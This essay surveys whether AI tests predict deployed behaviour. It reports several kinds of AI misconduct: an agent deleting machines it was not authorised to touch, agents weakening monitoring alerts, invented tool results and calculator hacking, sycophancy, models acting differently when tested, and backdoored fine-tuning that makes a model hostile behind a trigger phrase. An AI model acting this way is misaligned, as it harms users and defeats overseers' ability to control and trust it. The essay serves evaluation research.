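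The two models agree as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a collision knocked it into a new orbit, the Newtonian model, which uses only the last two positions, would be right again almost at once. A model that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would be using points from both the old orbit and the new one. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to work better in unfamiliar situations, though they did not test this. The ellipse model made smaller errors on ordinary orbits, so a developer who chose by test score would choose the model that probably works in fewer situations.

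These were small models trained only on orbits. A current chatbot can state Newton's law because the law appears many times in its training text, but that doesn't show the chatbot would apply it correctly to an unfamiliar problem.

### Knowing the definition

In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues used the term "Potemkin understanding" for cases where a model correctly answers the usual exam questions about a concept but fails to apply it. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem. It then completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, agreed that it didn't.

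They explain why a short exam works for people. Let H be the set of ways in which people understand or misunderstand a concept, and let h* be the correct one. A good exam is a set of questions S chosen so that any interpretation in H that matches h* on all of S also matches it everywhere else. Teachers can keep S short because they know the usual mistakes. A model may have an interpretation outside H that matches h* on every question in S but goes wrong elsewhere in ways no student would. If so, passing the exam doesn't show that the model understands the concept, as it would for a student.

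The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they classified examples, their error rate averaged 55%, on a scale where random guessing scores 100%. They also often failed to produce or edit examples correctly.

Failure to produce examples is weak evidence that a model misunderstands a concept in a way people don't, since plenty of people can define a sonnet but not write one. Rhyme may also be an unfair test for a system that receives text as tokens rather than sound. Failure to recognise examples is stronger evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to models of late 2026, but the argument about exams applies to any model whose mistakes differ from people's.

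### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, it gave dangerous advice or expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

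At least two rules fit the coding examples, which are to write insecure code and to be an assistant that harms its users. A control experiment supports the idea that the model had moved towards the second, broader rule. The team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which meant that harming the user no longer fitted the examples. The model still learned to write much the same code, but it did not become hostile elsewhere.

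In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to the unrelated questions were also hostile only when the phrase was present. Testers who did not know the phrase would have seen an ordinary assistant.

Later work suggests that greater capability does not remove the effect. Betley's team found it in roughly half of answers from the more capable GPT-4.1. Other researchers have produced it with bad medical or financial advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. All of these experiments used deliberately harmful training examples, so they do not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models hostile. But they do show that a company that fine-tunes a model for one job should retest it afterward, and on more than that job.

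### Can tests in one setting settle what happens in another?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan concludes from this kind of uncertainty that a large language model's good behaviour in a sandbox is no reason at all to expect good behaviour outside it. He argues that crash tests give people good reason to trust a car on the road because engineers also know why the car protects its passengers, which is that its frame absorbs the force of the impact. Nobody, he says, has that kind of knowledge about what a large language model has learned. He compares sandbox testing to watching a teenager stay sober at home, from which parents can infer little about how the teenager will behave at university. Arvan later extended the argument to interpretability, because he thinks researchers can never rule out every harmful rule that fits what they have observed so far.

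Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a narrower argument in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. He calls it the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters by what they said while he still had power over them. Developers test AI systems while people can still correct them or shut them down, so they can't cleanly test the most important thing, which is how the systems would behave if they had a real chance to take control. Carmakers can recall a car that fails a test, but people might be unable to correct an AI system after it failed in this way.

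*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* also describes a "lab mice" problem, in which the systems available for study lacked the abilities that would make future ones dangerous. That problem has eased now that OpenAI's agents have weakened the alerts meant to monitor them, but the King Lear problem has not. Karnofsky says that simulated opportunities to seize power and research on models' internals might help, and he claims only that measuring safety could be hard.

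Arvan's conclusion is too strong. David Hume pointed out in 1739 that nobody can justify predictions about the unobserved without assuming that it will resemble the observed, which is the assumption in question. The same problem applies to cars. Engineers know how a steel frame behaves in a crash because people have tested steel, and some rule as odd as grue would fit all of those tests but predict that the next frame will shatter. If a finite record gave no reason to expect anything, crash tests and theories of steel would both be worthless.

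Scientists deal with the problem of induction by varying the conditions and using what they already know. Mineralogists can dismiss grue because they know that traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and know of no way for a calendar date to affect those atoms. Developers can similarly distinguish "obey the user" from "obey the latest instruction" with a few tests in which the agent reads the web page after the user's instruction. Such tests never rule out every alternative explanation, so Arvan's argument is best read as a reason for evaluators to state what they are assuming when they apply a result to a new setting.

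Induction is harder for learned systems than for steel or emeralds. Training adjusts a model until it does well on examples that are often very similar to the test items, whereas steel was not selected for passing crash tests. We would therefore expect good scores on those items whether the model had learned the intended rule or a shortcut.

People are also poor judges of which rules a model will learn from examples. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that people can learn words from a few examples because they share a sense of which things are similar, and he suggested that this sense evolved. McCoy and colleagues make a related point about grammar. Children mostly arrive at the same rules despite hearing very different sentences, but the 100 copies of BERT in their study did not, even though all were trained on the same sentences. If a colleague follows an instruction correctly ten times,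 we can reasonably assume that she understands it in the usual way, but we have less reason to assume this of a model. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their sense of similarity may be closer to ours than BERT's was. Even so, the emergent misalignment experiments surprised people who work with these models every day.

Developers can copy a model, return it to the same starting point and change a single word of the prompt, thousands of times over. This lets them test rival explanations of its behaviour much faster than is possible in most sciences. The method works less well if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

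It also does not help much with Karnofsky's case. Engineers also face situations they cannot stage, such as the meltdown of a full-size reactor beside a city. They test the fuel, the pipes and the containment separately, and use physics to calculate how the whole plant would behave. A developer can likewise test an agent with small amounts of power, or with a simulated chance to take more. But no established theory lets the developer predict from those tests what the agent would do if the chance were real.

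## How well do capability tests predict success on new tasks?

Most people who rely on capability tests want to know whether a model can do a particular job. Suppose a model has scored 80% on exam questions about income tax. An accountant might ask whether it will get another exam question right (a new item), whether it can also draft a letter to the tax office (a new kind of task), or whether her clients will pay the right tax if they describe their affairs to it and act on its advice (real work with people). Researchers can now predict success on new items fairly well and on new kinds of task less well. The few studies that have compared test scores with results involving people have found large gaps.

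### Rating tasks by what they demand

The average score doesn't help the accountant predict whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, because it implies the same 80% chance for the easiest question and the hardest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question by its demands and each model by the demands it can meet.

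The team uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level. The team designed the levels so that roughly a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the level below.

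GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample of 900 ratings, it agreed closely with the consensus five people reached after discussion. All five were on the team, so they knew what the scales were supposed to mean.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. One large Llama model from Meta had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averaged 62% on the 3,785 questions used to measure it. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to that set would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

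Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a model whose four abilities are rated 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task whose corresponding demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. This table uses their numbers, with scales chosen to fit an imaginary task of dividing an estate between heirs by a complicated formula.

| Scale | Model's ability | Task's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 |
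| Applied knowledge, such as law | 4 | 1 |
| Understanding other people | 2 | 0 |

The model knows more law than the task needs, but it will probably fail because its quantitative reasoning is two levels too low. Suppose the chance of success on one scale is

P = 1/(1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the demand, a is the ability and k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1.5, the model's chance on the quantitative scale is 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. If a lawyer did the hardest calculations first and so cut the demand to 1, the chance on that scale would rise to about 82%.

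An ability profile therefore gives people some idea of what would change the result, which is one kind of understanding they might want. It resembles a teacher's remark that a pupil failed physics because of weak arithmetic. The teacher can test this by setting the same problem with easier numbers, but the remark doesn't explain why the pupil's arithmetic is weak.

### How accurate are the predictions?

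To make its predictions, the team trained a small program on each model's record. The program received the 18 demands of each question, a measure of how hard the answer was to guess, and whether the model had answered correctly. It then predicted the model's chance of success on questions left out of the training.

The researchers scored these predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect program would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives averages over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

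| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score is a weak baseline because it gives every question the same chance of success, so it predicts no better than a coin flip. The fine-tuned language model is a fairer comparison. It matched the demand ratings on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the benchmarks. The demand ratings also predicted a model's overall success rate well, with an average error of about four percentage points on new benchmarks.

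When tested on new benchmarks, the predictions lost more accuracy for models that reason at length before answering, which most resemble today's models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. If they are right, harder questions would solve the problem, but developers would have to keep adding them as models improve.

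Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of predictions that were right. The summary also illustrates why averages transfer badly. A model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another simply because the second is more demanding.

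Even the new benchmarks in this study were fairly similar to the old ones. All the questions were in text, and the team left out tasks that called for long answers or had several valid ones, such as writing a letter to the tax office, because a program could not grade them reliably. Very few questions required much understanding of other people, and none required an agent to work for hours with real tools.

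### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A simpler way to predict a model's score on one benchmark is to look at its scores on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a general factor, which he called g. Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. If x is a model's score on a benchmark, measured in standard deviations from the average model, then

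x = λg + e,

where g is the model's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is everything else. The general factor then explains a share λ² of the differences between models on that benchmark.

The average loading in Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models was 0.81, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and the factor explained about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It compares this with 40–60% for human tests.

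These shares make a single score sound easier to predict than it is. If two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.81 on the general factor, g, that factor gives them a correlation of 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. Knowing a model's score on one would reduce the typical error in predicting the other by only about a quarter. Combining many benchmarks gives a better estimate of g and therefore better predictions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category. It uses this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one index, which gives an expected score on each.

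Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch acknowledges in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. Shoe size similarly predicts reading ability well among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age, but it predicts very little within one school class. The correlation is likewise less useful to a company choosing between two models released in the same month. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch also found signs of a smaller second factor, on which a model scores highly if it is good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. This factor could matter more to the company than the general one.

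The number of factors also depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. One early study found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found one. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as a reason to doubt such results. Krakauer's analysis gives another reason for doubt, since the main factor weakened once reasoning models appeared. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating each model's abilities from its own answers alone.

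A common factor helps to rank models, but a ranking does not show whether any of them is good enough for a job. Researchers also cannot tell from benchmarks alone whether success in real work depends on the same factor. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, so one scale of difficulty does not fit both. Many jobs include such tasks, but exam writers seldom think to test them.

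### When members of the public use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford experiment that compared what models could do alone with what people achieved when using them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each scenario, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might be causing the symptoms.

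The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. Each person read one or two scenarios, said what the patient should do, and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

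The conversations show how the models' advantage was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below 94.9%, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Users then often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

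Bean, Payne and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, much as Anthropic recommends for safety tests. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios from real people. Simulated results only weakly predicted real results for the choice of response.

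This is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge alone did not help these users. It is weaker evidence about sick people, because the participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. Training users may not be enough to close the gap, since doctors have had similar trouble. The researchers cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

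### When maintainers review the code

In one comparison from software, the model does the whole task and people only judge the result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, maintainers also read the code before they merge it (add it to the shared version).

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 fixes by five models and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose fixes the maintainers would merge 34%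 of the time therefore scored 50%.

Even after this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when automated tests did. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes had bad style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. Automated tests can also be too strict and reject good fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen because the tests were written to check one particular change. METR found little sign of this in its sample, where maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one.

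The study shows that the automated score overstated how much finished work a project would have received, but METR does not conclude that the models lacked the skill to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer gets comments and tries again. The models might have scored much higher after one round of feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

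The result also bears on METR's 2025 trial, in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so the slowdown surprised METR and other experts. METR now finds the slowdown slightly less surprising, because code that passes the tests may still need a lot of repair.

### What a randomised trial adds, and what it costs

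In the Oxford study, about 43% of people with a chatbot chose the right response, twice what random guessing would achieve, but the control group did just as well without one. If the researchers had left out the control group, they might have concluded that chatbots help. A benchmark can't reveal this lack of benefit because it measures the model's answers, and the decision to use a chatbot depends on how well people would do without one.

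Random assignment also prevents the common mistake of crediting AI with differences between employees that existed beforehand. If employees choose whether to use AI, those who do may perform better because they were already keener or more skilled. Assigning them by chance makes the groups similar on average, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such a trial can still go wrong. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, or learn from colleagues who have one. The provider may update the model during the trial. Researchers can fix the model version, monitor what people use and randomize whole teams instead of individuals. But the fixed version may differ from the version available to the public by the end of the study, and each trial gives evidence about only one combination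 of model, task and users.

Trials also need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (z + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

responses from different people, where z depends on how strict the researchers are about false alarms. With the usual 5% limit, z is 1.96. An improvement from 43% to 53% would then take about 390 people per group, and an improvement from 43% to 48% about 1,550. The guidelines recommend a limit of 0.5% for new claims, which raises those numbers to about 660 and 2,630. Anyone who wants separate results for older people, or for each scenario, needs more again.

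The Oxford team paid its participants only about £2,900 in total and collected its data in eight weeks, although it had to replace 98 people when the models failed to respond. The £2,900 excludes the cost of seven doctors, the software and the researchers' own time. A similar trial with working accountants or nurses would cost far more, because each participant would give up hours of skilled work. Benchmarks need no participants, so developers can run them for every release.

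### How quickly the results go out of date

The last participant in the Oxford study finished in October 2024, and the journal published the results nearly 16 months later, in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then, so anyone deciding whether to trust a current chatbot was reading about an older one. METR published faster, but the newest model it tested was still about six months old when the results came out.

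The percentages go out of date first, but the types of failure can change almost as quickly. In METR's study, the share of acceptable fixes barely rose between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many failures changed from code that did not pass the tests to code that passed but was badly written. A project that relied on the tests to catch the older model's mistakes would have missed many of the newer one's. METR also found that maintainers' scores rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than automated scores. It regards this as weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

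Findings about people probably stay true longer. Patients will keep leaving out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter. But a newer model might ask about them, as a good doctor does. The Oxford researchers say it is unclear whether better models would get better results with real users.

Developers could update the two kinds of evidence at different rates. Once a new model has answered the questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection, training the program that predicts its results takes about four seconds on a laptop. Researchers could repeat a trial like Oxford's less often, using the same scenarios each time. The Oxford trial used three models of roughly the same generation, too few and too similar to show whether people do better with higher-scoring models. A series of trials on successive models could show that.

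## How well have safety tests predicted misbehaviour after release?

A developer can forecast how often a new model will mislead users, then release the model and count how often it does. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this on a large scale by simulating the deployment of several models and comparing the results with real use.

### How a simulated deployment works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, cuts each one off after a user message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list, and the team adds any it finds. For each kind on the list, the team writes fixed instructions for an AI grader, and the share of replies the grader flags is the forecast rate. After release, the same grader applies the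 same instructions to real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team compares the rate it finds with the forecast.

Let r(X → Y) be the rate at which model X shows some behaviour when it continues conversations that users held with model Y, and let r(X) be the rate in X's own conversations after release. The forecast is then

r(X) ≈ r(X → Y).

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. The team made 60 forecasts, one for each behaviour in each of the three later models.

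Forecasts are more convincing if the forecasters do not know the answer. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. It publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which were blind but came after the release.

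### Comparing the forecasts with real use

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's standard tests use challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one did, OpenAI expects more misbehaviour after release. These tests covered nine of the 20 behaviours. For those nine, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 92% of the time and the standard tests 54%. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

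The first two percentages come from only 13 cases, all large changes, of which the simulation got 12 right and the standard tests seven. Three of the standard tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict the direction of change. Williams and colleagues reasonably concentrate on large changes because those matter most to a release decision, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases that allow a comparison, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard tests 16. The standard tests did slightly better on the 14 smaller changes, with nine right against the simulation's eight.

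Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so when the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so a forecaster who knows only which ones are common will also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

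The table shows flagged replies per 100,000 for seven of the behaviours, including all five that more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Support for extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
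| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate. The forecasts for hate and extremism were above GPT-5.2's rates but well below the actual rates. The team forecast that emotional reliance and calculator hacking would be less common than with GPT-5.2, but they were about two and a half and three times as common, respectively.

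Overall, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well as simulating it. The team scored each forecast by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse, so the study found no significant gain over assuming that nothing changes (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05).

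A few behaviours largely determine that average. The simulation gained about as much on tool results as it lost on false statements of fact, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The result is also only weak evidence that simulation has no advantage, because it covers one release and 20 behaviours. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects, which made a prediction of "no change" hard to beat.

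The simulation did better than the standard tests on six of the nine behaviours where both gave a rate (p = 0.047). The team does not count this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the standard tests' forecasts after seeing the real rates. The original forecasts of 6 March did not significantly beat either alternative.

A developer would still have reason to prefer the simulation to assuming no change, because a developer who assumes no change never gets a warning. On that assumption, OpenAI would have had no sign in March 2026 that invented tool results were about to triple. But a developer could not have told from the forecasts alone that the one for tool results was nearly perfect and the one for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21.

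### Where the errors came from

A forecast like this can fail because people bring different conversations to a new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product's real conditions. After GPT-5.4's release, the team could separate these causes by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any difference between GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates on the two sets comes only from the conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same. Any difference between its simulated rate on its own conversations and its real rate after release comes from the simulation.

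Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference. The finding is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask. However, the simulation's errors sometimes partly cancelled other errors in the forecast, so a better simulation could make some forecasts worse.

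The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI keeps adjusting the standing instructions it gives its models. Even a perfect simulation of one week would therefore miss some of what happened the next week. The team thinks its predictions might have been more accurate if it had used only the most recent conversations.

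OpenAI has since found a way to check for simulation errors before a release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on testing that model, describes how the company had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations and compared the result with GPT-5.5's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar faults. OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, so that any distortion affecting both models equally would cancel. It forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and make about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a job. The distortions don't fully cancel if the simulation affects the new model's behaviour more than the old one's, which could easily happen when the new model uses its tools differently.

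These improvements make the method harder to check, and a new method can be trusted only if it stays the same long enough for its users to check it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also included forecasts, with a warning that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the method so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with how GPT-5.5 behaved after release.

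### Conversations and tasks outside the study

The study covers ordinary chat. It excludes conversations with attached files, temporary chats, employees' conversations, the version of ChatGPT sold to large companies, and all use of the model through other firms' software or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excludes people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If a bank builds a product on GPT-5.4, the forecasts give it no direct evidence of how the model will behave with its customers.

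The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. Early experiments with longer continuations did not improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about faults that a grader can recognise in a single reply.

Tests can also miss rare and severe harms, for the reasons behind the rule of three. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations to test and then correcting for that choice. They accept that even this would not find a failure that depends on a new ability if none of the old conversations call for that ability.

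Long agent tasks are hard to test before release because the agent needs tools to do the task but might do real damage with real ones. The team had another AI model imitate the tools, and worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the tested agent ran a command, the imitating model wrote what the computer would have returned. To do this, it used the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

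To check how realistic the simulation was, the team showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. The simulated session passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, which is about what guessing would produce. This is good evidence that the simulated sessions looked real to that judge, but realistic sessions can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

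The GPT-5.6 card reports that OpenAI simulated the internal use of GPT-5.6 as a coding agent and forecast that it would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real sessions, it found an increase of similar size, from a low base. In one session, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and deleted files without asking.

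This is the most encouraging result so far for forecasts about agents. It is not a pure forecast, though, because some of the sessions OpenAI used for the simulation came from employees who were already working with a near-final version of GPT-5.6.

### The developer as its own examiner

OpenAI trained these models, owns the conversations, wrote the graders' instructions, ran the comparison and decides what to release. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its tests work. The team registered its forecasts publicly, which leaves less room to bias the analysis, and it reported results that were unfavourable to the method. It also corrected a copying error that had overstated how well the simulation did compared with assuming no change. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the counts against the real conversations.

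OpenAI used the same grader before and after release. If that grader misses half of all invented search results, both the forecast and the measured rate will be half of what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study measures how well OpenAI predicts its graders' verdicts, so its value depends on how well those verdicts match what users experience. To detect deception, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may reveal intentions less plainly in future models.

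Graders may be weakest on misbehaviour that nobody has described to them. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions and had the monitor judge examples of that kind. The monitor still gave 95% of the severe cases one of the two highest ratings it used in practice, but it gave the highest rating to fewer than half of them. Human reviewers mainly read the cases with the highest rating.

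Outsiders can repeat part of the work. The team ran its models on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to challenge a developer's forecast, but would need the developer's records to find out who was right.

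### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In some of the most informative cases, the tests missed the problem altogether. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

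OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. Results from its standard tests, including those of behaviour, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model thought this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update based on the A/B test and later called this the wrong decision.

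The A/B test had little chance of catching the fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which the update had also used as a new training signal. Training had thus pushed the model towards replies that raised the same number OpenAI then used to judge it, an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI believes the new signal helped make the model more sycophantic, because people sometimes prefer to be agreed with. Each of the update's other changes had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and the company thinks the harm may have come from the combination.

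Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the missing test suggests that OpenAI released the update too early. That is fair, since the company knew about the risk and could have written a test for it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against the tests OpenAI ran than against testing in general. It also shows that a vague impression from experienced people can be more useful than a large, precise measurement of something else. OpenAI has since promised to let such impressions block a release even when the numbers look good.

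Simulated deployment might have caught the problem with GPT-4o, because the automated audit looks for faults that no one has listed. But the forecast for emotional reliance, one of the tracked behaviours closest to that problem, was among the least accurate for GPT-5.4. A developer can therefore test for the right behaviour and still badly misjudge how often it occurs.

### The long-running model and tests built from incidents

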